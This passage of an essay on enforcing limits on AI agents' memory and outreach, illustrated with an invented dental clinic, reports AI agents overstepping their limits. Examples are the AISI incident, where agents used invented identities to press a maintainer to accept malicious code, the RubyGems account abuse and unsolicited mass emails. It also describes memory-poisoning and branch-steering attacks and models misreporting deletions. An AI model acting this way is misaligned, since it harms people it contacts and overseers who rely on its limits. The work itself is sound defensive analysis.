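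The system was much less useful as a result, withholding at least one necessary permission in 23 percent of tasks. Noyan had decided in advance that a deployable system should do this in fewer than 10 percent, with an average precision of at least 0.90, and no configuration met both conditions. The security figure also overstates the security of strict systems because it counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, as the classifier, the system withheld a necessary permission in 11 percent of tasks, compared with 21 percent for RoBERTa-large, but granted an unnecessary one in 42 percent, compared with 23 percent.

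The combination rules added nothing while the classifier was working. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules cut three departments' risk scores by 11.5 to 13.6 percent, but they also blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks.

The classifier handled the permission to send external email, the one closest to outreach, poorly. When Noyan simulated using a fixed list of approved cases for that permission instead, precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks with something missing fell from 21 to 18 percent. All 600 requests were legitimate, though, and Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much if an attacker can influence the task's description.

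### Agents that write capability-safe code

An agent given permissions at the start of a task can still combine them in any order. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*, control this more finely by having the agent write a short program in Scala 3 instead of calling tools one at a time. A compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs.

In this design the capabilities are variables in the program, and a feature called capture checking records in the type of each value which of them that value can reach. *LACUNA* (2026), a related paper on agents that write Scala, explains the notation, which for the clinic might look like this:

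```
val shorten: String -> String          // can use no capability
val notify:  String ->{phone} Unit     // can use phone and nothing else
```

Both functions take a piece of text. If the agent writes a version of `shorten` that secretly sends the text somewhere, the compiler rejects the program. A function without capabilities is called pure. A harness can require the part of a program that handles confidential data to be pure, which Odersky and colleagues call local purity. At the clinic, the assistant could then process a patient's record in a step that cannot send it anywhere.

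All this depends on the agent's code not being able to escape the type system. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a longer account of the project, describes a safe mode that excludes features a program could use to hide its capabilities. The code can reach files, processes, the network and sub-agents only through a special library. Safe mode still permits exceptions, the error signals that interrupt a program. These can leak information, so the design has to contain them separately.

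Odersky and colleagues report that agents wrote code in this style with no significant loss in task performance, and that the type system reliably prevented leaks and malicious side effects. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that an extended form of capture checking, the underlying language's method for tracking capabilities, is type-safe. The proof covers a formal model of the language, so a mistake in the compiler or the library could still leave a gap.

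For social powers, the main weakness is that the types control which resources a program can use, but not what it says through them. A program that properly holds `phone` can send any text through it. A reminder and a sales pitch both have type `String`, so the compiler can't distinguish them.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

Capability-safe code limits what a program can reach, but a stranger's email might still influence which program the model writes. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and explains how it works.

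The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts what the plan asks for. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. Suppose the clinic's receptionist asks the assistant to send Thursday's patient list to the duty dentist, whose address is in the email about the rota. The plan might be:

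```
email    = find_email("rota")
address  = ask_second_model("What is the duty dentist's address?", email)
patients = patients_on("Thursday")
send_email(address, patients)
```

An attacker who plants a false rota email cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that writes it never reads the email. But the attacker can supply a false address, and a correct plan would then send the patient list to a stranger. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. When the plan reaches `send_email`, a policy written as a Python function compares the recipient with the permitted readers of the patient list. The false address is not among them, so the interpreter blocks the call.

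*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the CaMeL design to groups of agents, summarises CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. CaMeL was substantially more secure than three common defences (reducing the set of tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text), with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

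The guarantee limits which steps the agent can take, but untrusted data can still influence which of those steps it takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans need many branches because the planning model cannot see what will appear. An attacker can display a fake button that leads the agent down a dangerous branch already in the plan. The paper calls this branch steering. At the clinic, it would need no technical skill. If the plan offers an urgent slot to anyone who reports pain, a patient can jump the queue by claiming to be in pain.

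### A test for limits on social powers

These designs all rely on a model's judgement at some stage, to predict permissions, write a program or draw up a plan. Fixed code then enforces the result without interpreting prose. This suggests that a limit on memory, outreach or persuasion is enforceable when the harness can apply it using the tool call and its recorded history, without judging meaning. The call consists of the tool's name and the values passed to it. The history includes earlier calls, labels on data, and facts that other software has recorded, such as bookings.

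| Limit at the clinic | What the harness would have to check | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| At most two texts per appointment | The number of earlier reminders for that booking | Yes |
| No treatment notes in reminders | Which fields the template uses | Yes |
| Delete added preferences after two years without a visit | The date of the last visit | Yes |
| Move a booking only after the patient confirms | Whether the patient agreed to that slot | Yes, if the patient presses a button; no, if a model interprets a reply |
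| Mention whitening at most once in six months | Whether an earlier message mentioned it | Only in part: a search for "whitening" misses "a brighter smile" |
| Pass clinical questions to staff | Whether a question is clinical | No |
| Describe whitening fairly | Emphasis, omissions and tone | No |

As the confirmation row shows, a designer can sometimes make a limit enforceable by changing what the software records. But the record has to come from somewhere other than the model. If the model fills in a field saying that the patient agreed, the harness is only checking the model's own assessment. *Authorization Architectures* raises the same concern about access rules that depend on the purpose of a call or the sensitivity of data, when the model being governed supplies that information.

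A session's history can also justify stricter rules than a single call would. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a session that has once had access to private data still counts as exposed to it after the access ends. The harness can apply that rule without knowing what the agent learned.

A second model can check the limits that fail the test, but its results are estimates. Anthropic uses such a classifier to approve or block actions by its coding agent. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports 54 and 37 percent on its two error measures for the checker in Claude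 Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

That study also found that much of the difficulty came from vague requests. It added eight statements of what each kind of task allowed. Together with the original requests, these gave the correct answer for all 389 combinations of request and target that came up. A designer can list many of those targets in advance, such as running jobs and old branches of code, but cannot list every sentence that would put pressure on a patient.

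## Limiting what an agent remembers about people

Memory is the most like a file of the three social powers, because it leaves records that ordinary software can label, count and delete. But agents also summarise those records, combine them and repeat them to other people, and a limit on the original record does not automatically apply to the copies.

### From a remark to a later prompt

A language model retains nothing between conversations. An agent appears to remember because its harness saves text in one session and adds it to the prompt in another. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing memory systems, divides this process into four operations. The system retains new information, often by extracting short facts from a conversation. It consolidates entries by merging duplicates, writing summaries and resolving contradictions. It recalls entries relevant to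 a new request, and it deletes entries on demand.

In some assistants, the model decides what to save by calling a memory tool. In others, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and picks out what to keep. Many systems recall memories by searching for the entries closest in meaning to the new request. But according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models use stored memories, the large chat assistants usually seem to more simply put a fixed set of memories about the user into every conversation. This gives the model ambient authority over a person's history, since it receives a request for a recipe together with whatever the user once said about a divorce.

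### Five grants in place of one

A single permission called "memory" covers at least five powers, and a task may need one without the others. Suppose a patient of the invented dental clinic mentions a fear of needles while rescheduling an appointment. The assistant should note this so that the nurse can allow extra time. The clinic also sells sedation, but the note must not lead to a message offering it.

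| Grant | What it allows | Limit for "afraid of needles" |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Add or change an entry | Only from the patient's own message, in a fixed field |
| Read | Put the entry into a prompt | Only when preparing a visit |
| Infer | Draw conclusions from entries and store them | No stored conclusions about health, mood or money |
| Share | Pass the entry to someone | Only the dentist and nurse treating the patient |
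| Retain | Keep the entry | Until two years pass without a visit |

The clinic's original grant let the assistant add only preferred hours and language, so the clinic has to create a field for such notes. An entry might look like this:

```
about:      patient 2217
field:      comfort
value:      needles
source:     patient's text message, 3 March; confirmed by patient
audience:   patient, clinic
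purposes:   prepare_visit
share with: treating dentist, nurse
expires:    two years after last visit
```

Each line sets a condition the harness can check. The harness saves a value only if it is on a short list, with entries such as needles, noise or lying flat, and the patient has pressed a button to confirm it. A list is less expressive than free text, but nobody can hide an instruction or a stray diagnosis in it.

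Alternatively, a model can compare each new entry with a policy written in ordinary language. Goel and colleagues tried this with twelve policies, each banning one kind of information, such as health. With the check, their prototype memory system later recalled at most 15.6 percent of the banned facts, but its recall of permitted facts fell from 100 percent to 84.5 percent.

### Audience and purpose

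The audience line follows a rule from Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*. Every entry carries the set of people who were present when the agent recorded it, $A$. It may enter a prompt only if everyone in the current conversation, $V$, belongs to that set:

$$V \subseteq A$$

Suppose a seventeen-year-old tells the assistant about the needles, and his mother later joins the conversation to change the booking. She is not in the note's audience, so the harness filters out the note before the model reads anything. A separate store for each patient would not keep the note from her, because it does not distinguish what the son said alone from what he said in front of his mother. If the software cannot tell who is present, it uses only public entries. Liu ran 79 synthetic scenarios, and no forbidden fact reached a prompt. A fixed rule should allow no leaks, so the result mainly confirms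 that the software applied the rule.

The audience rule does nothing about sedation, however. The patient was present when the assistant recorded the note, so an offer addressed to that patient passes the check. Only the purpose label stops it:

```
recall(patient, task, viewers):
    for entry in store[patient]:
        if task.purpose in entry.purposes
           and every viewer is in entry.audience
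           and today is before entry.expiry:
            add entry to the prompt
```

The harness must take the purpose from its own record of the job it started, not from the model. It gives the note to a job that prepares tomorrow's visits, but not to one that answers a question about prices and may then mention a treatment.

This does not cover the conversation in which the patient first mentions needles, because the model reads the remark before any entry exists. Once a comfort note is written or read in a session, the harness can withdraw the assistant's permission to mention treatments for the rest of that session, much as Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose for sessions that have had access to private data. If the patient asks about sedation, the assistant passes the question to staff. This safeguard does not apply if the model reads the remark but never proposes an entry.

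Purpose labels suit the clinic because it has a few fixed jobs, but a personal assistant has no fixed set. Tonni and Shahid (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, give the example of a desk that someone bought to fit a temporary workspace. The purchase should guide advice on a matching shelf, but perhaps not on furniture for a new home. They tested ways of deciding whether a new request continues an old task. Comparing task names recognised only 3 of the 12 requests that continued one. A language model recognised 11 of the 12 with no false matches, but using it makes the check depend on a model's judgement again. Their prototype instead uses task names that the person confirms, and it blocked all 12 requests that continued a task under a different name.

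### Sharing and inference

Purpose and audience labels are a crude version of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy. As *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) summarises it, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the context in which someone shared the information. Those norms depend on the type of information, its subject, the sender, the recipient and the terms of the exchange. For example, if a patient tells a nurse about a fear, passing that information to the sales desk would break the norms under which the patient shared it.

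Models apply such norms unreliably. Goel and colleagues loaded memory systems with personal facts, some suitable for a given recipient and some not, and asked an agent to write a message. With HippoRAG 2, a published memory system, the agent wrote helpful messages in 94.8 percent of 729 tasks but made at least one improper disclosure in 71.7 percent. They also built a prototype and added a model that withheld sensitive entries unless the task clearly needed them. Improper disclosures fell from 57.6 to 31.8 percent of tasks, while helpful messages fell only from 74.9 to 70.1 percent.

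Small leak rates also add up over time. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had wrongly disclosed about 26 percent of a user's attributes after 48 tasks. Special training kept that share below 5 percent. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites rates of up to 69 percent for leading models on the same benchmark.

Labels on individual entries also miss facts that no single entry contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who gives the date of an appointment in one session and the code used to book it in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three sessions reveal where the user will be on that date and why.

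The researchers built 288 cases of this kind, gave the sessions to six memory systems, and then set the agent an ordinary task, such as asking to change a payment date. In 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases, depending on the memory system, the agent stated the complete sensitive fact in at least two of three attempts, although it had been instructed not to volunteer private facts. With the whole history in the prompt, it did so in 22.9 percent of cases. Selective recall therefore reduced disclosure, but partly by losing information. The system with the lowest disclosure rate delivered all the relevant details in only 60.2 percent of trials.

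A harness can't stop a model from connecting facts in its prompt, but it can supply fewer of them at once and provide no field for storing the conclusion. Removing the links between sessions may also help. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues found that removing shared identifiers and other connecting clues could change whether the agent stated the fact, even though every detail was still visible. The clinic could apply this by keeping treatment codes out of any prompt that contains a comfort note.

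### False entries that steer later sessions

An attacker who gets one false entry into an agent's memory can influence sessions long afterwards. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The document contains an instruction designed to make the assistant save a false fact about the user, such as a preference for one brand or a wish to have all exported files sent to a certain address.

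The researchers combined 700 pairs of documents and false memories with a reusable instruction refined by automated search. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of the false entries about preferences and behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2 percent. For entries meant to trigger actions with tools, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5 percent.

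The researchers then mixed false entries with genuine ones and started new sessions without the document. When the user's request was related to the false entry, a memory manager retrieved it at least 90 percent of the time. After retrieval, the six models followed it in 42 to 85 percent of conversations and 60 to 89 percent of tasks with tools. Unrelated requests rarely triggered the false entry. Measured from the document to later behaviour, the attack succeeded in 41 to 74 percent of related conversations and 3 to 66 percent of related tasks with tools.

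Warnings in the prompt protected some models but not others. One optimised warning cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 saved false preferences from 95.0 to 6.2 percent, but an attack adapted to the warning raised it to 64.6 percent. Using a second model to screen entries also helped but did not solve the problem. In 360 tests by Goel and colleagues, planted entries influenced the answer 60 percent of the time with no screening, 15 percent with screening before storage, and 18 percent with screening at recall.

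If the harness records where each entry came from, it can enforce a firmer rule that only a person's own messages can create entries about that person. It can apply this rule without judging meaning, as long as the program that writes memories never reads the documents. If a patient forwards a letter saying that the patient has agreed to sedation at every visit, the letter cannot become a memory. Liu's audience label adds less here, because it stops a false entry from spreading to new people but not from misleading those already in its audience.

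Agents do better on long tasks when they save and recall information freely, so these restrictions reduce their performance. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and recalling freely also gives attackers more openings.

### True entries and flattery

Even accurate memories can do harm by making a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the narrator was at fault in any way.

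Without any context, the rate ranged from 30 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised it by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding the full conversations instead raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the difference. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

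In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of knowing the user from the effect of extra text. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and counted only agreement with claims that needed correction or qualification. A one-paragraph profile of the right user, placed directly before the message, raised this agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of the wrong user made little difference, and a long, unrelated technical conversation slightly reduced agreement.

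This suggests that the fit between profile and user matters. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Only 5.5 percent of its sycophantic cases were specific to a few profiles, and most queries that drew flattery drew it under most profiles. If that is right, removing one sensitive detail will not help much. A blunter limit on the read grant, compatible with both findings, is to leave the profile out whenever the task is to check, correct or judge, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend. This doesn't require identifying which details cause the flattery, although the harness still has to recognise such tasks.

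### What deletion leaves behind

A patient who asks the assistant to forget about the needles probably expects the information to be gone. Goel and colleagues gave agents chains of related facts, asked them to delete one and change another, and then questioned them again. The best of five memory systems erased 47 of 100 facts, the next best erased 19, and the other three erased none. Each edit required a system to drop the old value and update everything that depended on it, and no system carried out more than 3.7 percent of the edits. The set-up accounts for some of these failures, because one product, Mem0, can delete a record by its number, but the agent in the test did not have access to that function.

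Even the successful deletions were partial. The best system hid the chosen entries from search but kept them in its raw log. Its confirmation covered only those entries, not every other mention of the same information.

Summaries are harder still. If consolidation has turned the patient's note into "nervous, book longer visits, prefers mornings", then deleting the note leaves the sentence intact. Liu met the same difficulty with access. A summary that merges facts from several audiences has no label for each fact, so Liu's system withholds the whole summary from everyone except the agent's owner. Deletion works better if every derived entry lists its sources:

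```
forget(entry):
    for item in everything made from entry:
        forget(item)
        rebuild item from its other sources, if any
    delete entry
    list everyone who has already received it
```

The last line can only inform the patient. Yang and colleagues point out that deleting a record does not take back what a recipient has learned, so the assistant cannot undo having told the nurse. The harness's logs may also hold a copy, as a second memory with its own retention period.

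The confirmation should come from this code, not from the model. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, advises developers to test that a chatbot has deleted the information and not just suppressed it temporarily, and warns that the chatbot may misreport the outcome of a request. Models can also go along with a user's account of a memory they never stored, an error that *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for.

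### The cost of forgetting

An agent that forgets everything avoids all these problems but is often useless. On one benchmark of questions about earlier conversations, Goel and colleagues found that systems answered 6.8 percent correctly without memory and 51 to 73 percent with it. On tasks where an agent could learn from problems it had already solved, memory raised no system's score by more than 1.4 percentage points. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from remembering what people had said, and that information needs the tightest limits.

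Crude filters lose much of that benefit. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues required a closer match in meaning between the request and the stored memory. At the strictest setting, the share of cases in which memories from unrelated parts of the user's life distorted answers fell from 50 percent to zero, and sycophantic failures fell from 88 to 14 percent. But the models failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 97 percent of cases, up from 20. Using a second model to choose the memories preserved more of the benefit but barely reduced sycophancy. The researchers had searched for cases that provoke failures, so the rates do not describe everyday use, though the trade-off probably occurs there too. Purpose labels should work better at the clinic because they select notes by job rather than by resemblance, though the agent would still miss a useful note if someone forgot to label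 it.

At the clinic, a patient would only have to mention the needles again, but for users of companion products the loss can be emotional. Lee (2024) notes in *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* that the sudden shutdown of the chatbot Soulmate left many users distraught.

Old entries can also cause harm. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes a hypothetical agent that disqualifies its user from benefits by submitting an outdated medical record. When the comfort note expires, the assistant could ask at the next booking whether it still applies, instead of silently deleting it.

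### Who approves an entry

Designers disagree about whether an agent should ask before it remembers something about a person. Some favor asking every time because people cannot foresee how the agent will use an entry months later. New America argues that consent has come to mean little when one request can set off actions across dozens of services that the user never sees. Advocates of free recording reply that friends do not ask permission to remember small things, and that constant requests would make a relationship feel bureaucratic. People also stop reading approval requests when they are frequent, as they do with security prompts. These advocates would let the agent save routine details, as long as the person can inspect and correct them.

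Free recording has a practical weakness because inspection and correction barely work yet. When Goel and colleagues asked agents what they had stored on a topic, the answers scored between 66 and 84 percent for completeness and accuracy, and edits to the stored information almost always failed. Studies reviewed in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* found that users of ChatGPT's memory value being remembered but don't fully know what it stores. People need a plain list of entries with a delete button beside each one, so that they can make corrections without relying on the agent.

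A standing rule, which the person sets once, is a possible compromise, but people may misunderstand the rule they choose. Tonni and Shahid asked 20 classmates and friends to choose such a rule for the desk purchase, showed them one use it allowed and one it blocked, and had them predict two more. Ten were wrong or unsure about at least one. The sample was tiny and there was no comparison group, but uninformative examples probably caused the errors. For one typical rule, an editor could show 39 pairs of examples, and 36 of them included a blocked use that every available rule would block, so people couldn't use it to tell the rules apart. Three or four well-chosen examples would have identified the rule exactly. Tonni and Shahid also cite a study by Ting Yan in which standing policies blocked less overreach by agents than review of each action did, because most of the rules people wrote just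 told the agent to ask.

The better compromise is probably to set memory rules by field and by source. The clinic's assistant could record language and preferred hours freely, show them in a list and let them expire. Before storing a comfort note, it would ask once and name the use, as in "Shall I tell the nurse?" Without explicit approval, it would store nothing from a forwarded document and no conclusion of its own. Someone would still have to review the fields together, because a date and a booking code can each look routine but be revealing in combination, as in the counselling example.

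Approval also has to come from the person the entry describes, who isn't always the user. If the receptionist tells the assistant that a patient is difficult, the receptionist can't approve that entry for the patient. The clinic could refuse such entries or include them in the list that the patient can see.

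## Limiting whom an agent may contact

Outreach is the closest of the three social powers to an object capability. Every message needs an address and a channel, and the harness can hold both. It can then count messages, block them or close the channel without evaluating their content.

This works only if the channel can reach only particular people. In December 2025, AI Village, a project in which the public can watch AI agents pursue open-ended goals, asked its agents to perform random acts of kindness. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, several of whom complained, according to the project's summary in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. The programmer and blogger Willison found that the agents wrote from an ordinary Gmail account, and that one had worked out how to get a programmer's email address from the public record of a code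 change. An email address is only a name, like the file names in Hardy's story, and the Gmail account could write to any address, so it didn't matter that nobody had given the agent this one.

### Consent as a reference

*OcapPub* (Lemmer-Webber, 2019), which predates these agents, is the most developed attempt to turn contact into a capability. It proposes doing this for ActivityPub, a standard that lets people on separately run social media servers exchange messages. ActivityPub does not specify how servers should decide who may do what, so they improvise.

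Lemmer-Webber starts from the idea that unwanted messages tend to come from unwanted connections. In a "network of consent", messages travel only along connections people have deliberately made. Alice consents to hear from Carol by giving Carol a reference to Alice's inbox. In the simplest version, the reference is a web address containing a random string too long to guess. Anyone who has the address can write to Alice, and the server does not need to check who they are.

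Connections then spread by introduction, much as people pass on phone numbers. This applies the transfer rule for object capabilities to people. If Alice gives Bob a reference to Carol, Bob can write to Carol, even though Carol agreed to hear only from Alice. Lemmer-Webber accepts that no protocol can prevent this, because Alice could always forward Bob's messages.

The remedy is to give each person a separate reference. If strangers start writing through the reference Carol gave Alice, Carol can revoke it without affecting anyone else's. Separate references can also carry different limits. In Lemmer-Webber's example, Alice lets friends add names to a party's guest list. Bob's and Lem's references allow any number of additions, and Carol's stops working after three. When far more than three nonsense names appear overnight, Alice knows that Carol's reference was not the source and revokes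 the other two. The same kind of counter could limit messages to an inbox.

Strangers hold no reference to Alice, so Lemmer-Webber lets Alice restrict first contact. Alice might refuse strangers' messages, send them to a moderator, or require two postage stamps with each. If Alice likes Bob's message, Alice can refund the stamps and give Bob a reference that lets Bob write without them, while a spammer loses the stamps. During a wave of abuse, Alice can require more stamps or close the public inbox, and friends can still write because they hold their own references.

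Charging for each message deters only senders whose messages earn less than they cost. Suppose a dental clinic had to pay 20p for each message to its 4,000 patients. Sending them all one advertisement for teeth whitening would cost £800, but four sales at £250 each would bring in £1,000. The clinic's AI assistant would also be spending the clinic's money, not its own. A price therefore can't replace a limit on the number of messages.

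The random addresses can also leak. Lemmer-Webber warns that someone can photograph one on a screen and that scripts on a web page can read it. The risk is greater with a language model, because an address in the prompt is ordinary text that the model may repeat to anyone. The harness should keep the address and show the model only a label for it.

*OcapPub* proposes a design rather than describing a tested system. Lemmer-Webber calls the paper incomplete, and its sections on limitations and on controlling who can send you messages have headings but no text. At a conference session recorded in SocialHub's *OcapPub*, participants listed easy delegation among the problems and noted that users ask where the extra security is. Lemmer-Webber has since carried the ideas into a project called Spritely. In the project's 2022 draft, *Spritely for Secure Applications and Communities*, Lemmer-Webber,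 Farmer and Tallon mention stamps and friend-of-a-friend introductions only as possible demonstrations.

### The case against lists

Most systems control contact with lists. A blocklist names the senders to refuse, but Lemmer-Webber argues that it fails once new accounts and servers cost almost nothing, because another appears whenever administrators block one. Administrators begin to share their lists to save work, then quarrel over who belongs on them, and some servers are blocked without their operators knowing why.

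Tired administrators may switch to an allow-list, which names the few servers they trust. Newcomers then can't reach anyone, and users drift to the handful of servers that everyone accepts. The network becomes centralised again, which its founders wanted to avoid. Lemmer-Webber also thinks that trusting or blocking a whole server, or even a whole identity, is too coarse, because one person may be a mathematics professor, a fan-fiction writer and a tabletop gamer, with different norms in each community.

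Lemmer-Webber considers content filters a useful supplement but not a foundation. The filters block some legitimate material, and programs can increasingly generate text that evades them.

The argument against blocklists applies fully to agents, which can open accounts faster than people can. Allow-lists are easier to defend at the clinic, because a list of 4,000 patients keeps the assistant from writing to strangers. But the list doesn't record why the assistant may write to someone, how often, or until when, so a patient who last visited three years ago is still on it. If the clinic added those details to each entry, it would have something very close to a set of contact grants.

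### The clinic's contact grant

The reminder function described earlier let the model name any booking, and the harness checked whether a reminder was due. With a contact grant, the booking itself creates the right to send one:

```
when a patient or receptionist makes a booking:
    contact = new grant
        recipient: the patient's mobile number
        sender:    the clinic, marked as automated
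        template:  appointment reminder
        left:      2
        opens:     7 days before the visit
        closes:    when the visit ends
    give the reminder job a reference to contact

send(contact):
    if contact is not open, or left is 0,
       or the time is before 9:00 or after 18:00:
        refuse
    left = left - 1
    text the recipient
```

Suppose the clinic has 300 upcoming appointments, each with a different patient. The assistant's grants let it send 600 messages in total to those 300 patients. A general messaging key, such as the password to the clinic's texting account, would let it text all 4,000 patients and anyone else with a phone. Each grant also has an opening date, so if the appointments are spread evenly over four weeks, only about 75 grants are open at any time. An attacker who took control of the assistant today could then send at most 150 texts before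 more grants opened.

How a grant begins and ends matters as much as the number of texts it allows. The assistant may move a booking three times. If every move created a new grant, one appointment could produce eight texts instead of two, so a moved booking has to keep its existing grant and count. If the assistant could trigger a grant by making a booking without the patient, it could give itself permission to write, so only a patient's confirmation or a receptionist's entry should trigger one. A cancellation should close the grant. A reply of "STOP" should also close it and prevent later bookings from opening new ones. The harness can recognise "STOP" on its own, but it would need a model to recognise "please leave me alone".

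This is weaker than the consent in *OcapPub*, where the recipient hands out the reference and can switch it off. A patient usually has one phone number and cannot give the clinic a separate version of it. The clinic's software creates the grant on the patient's behalf, so the limit binds the assistant but nobody else who knows the number.

The assistant needs a separate grant for replies, or it could not answer the patient with the swollen jaw at 21:00. The simplest rule allows one reply to the sender of each incoming message. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers tested OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026, an agent without such a rule was told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering the same emails because nobody had specified when to stop. The researchers eventually restricted it to unread emails.

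Limiting the assistant to one reply per message does not stop two automated systems from answering each other indefinitely. In another test, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's posts, and they did so for about an hour. The clinic therefore also needs a daily cap for each conversation, after which the assistant passes the patient to staff.

### Rules for unprompted chatbot messages

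Companies that want chatbots to start conversations have written similar limits. In 2025, Business Insider obtained guidelines for customisable chatbots that Meta was developing for Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to SiliconANGLE's summary in *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), a bot may write first only to someone who has sent at least five messages in the past 14 days. It may do so once, and must not write again if the person does not respond. Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature, according to heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*.

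Software can enforce all of these rules by counting. The rule about silence also makes sense for friendly messages, since it spares people from having to refuse. It would suit the clinic less well, because a patient who ignores one reminder may need another.

The main difference is what gives the agent permission to make contact. A patient who books a visit wants to attend it, and a reminder helps them do so. Someone who sends a bot five messages about films has shown an interest in talking about films that day, but has not asked to hear from it next week. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* reports that the guidelines list user retention as one of the purposes.

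The clinic's grant also ends with the visit, whereas Meta's condition can be met repeatedly. If every active fortnight allowed another message, someone who chatted daily could receive 26 a year from each bot. The heaviest users would always qualify, including any who were trying to cut down. A bot could instead ask at the end of a conversation whether to write when a particular soundtrack comes out. If the user agreed, the grant would cover one message on that subject and end once it was sent.

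### Accounts and identities

An agent that can open accounts, choose its sender's name or post in public can get round most limits on its messages, so the clinic should treat these as separate grants:

| Grant | What the clinic's assistant receives |
|---|---|
| Create accounts | Nothing; staff open every account it uses |
| Speak under a name | The clinic's name, with an "automated" label that the harness adds |
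| Publish | Changes to opening hours, from a template; anything else waits as a draft for the manager |

The most serious recent example of missing account limits comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. It also sent messages to other real people. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

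AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. The same access let them register accounts and write to strangers, which the task did not require. No one had told them not to deceive people, because with earlier models it had not been clear that the instruction was necessary.

Experts disagree about how alarming this behaviour is. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and some task descriptions wrongly implied that there was no legitimate solution. AISI also can't tell how far the agents treated the people they contacted as part of a fictional test. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research takes the behaviour more seriously because several developers' models have behaved similarly. On either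 view, a narrower grant would have prevented much of the contact.

AISI now plans finer network controls and will require a justification for internet access. A list of permitted websites would not be enough, since the sites that supply software often let users message its maintainers. But posting on these sites usually requires an account, so an agent with no account and no way to create one could still download the software but usually couldn't message its maintainers.

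Mass registration also harms people the agent never contacts. In May 2026, agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributes the attack to internal OpenAI agents, based on the packages and without access to the agents' records. It reports that the agents got around email confirmation to open many accounts. RubyGems paused new sign-ups for everyone, according to an announcement quoted in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026).

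Extra accounts also defeat limits that count messages per sender. An agent with ten accounts, each limited to two messages, can send one person twenty. The limit should therefore count messages per recipient, as the contact grant does. An agent gains very little from new identities in *OcapPub*, because each one starts without references and has to pay for first contact.

### Speaking under another name

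The name on a message affects how people respond to it, so the harness should set it. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to send an email that appeared to come from the researcher's own account. Ash refused, and kept refusing when told it was a harmless exercise. This was the right result, but it depended on the model's decision. If the mail tool fills in the sender's name and address, the model cannot forge them.

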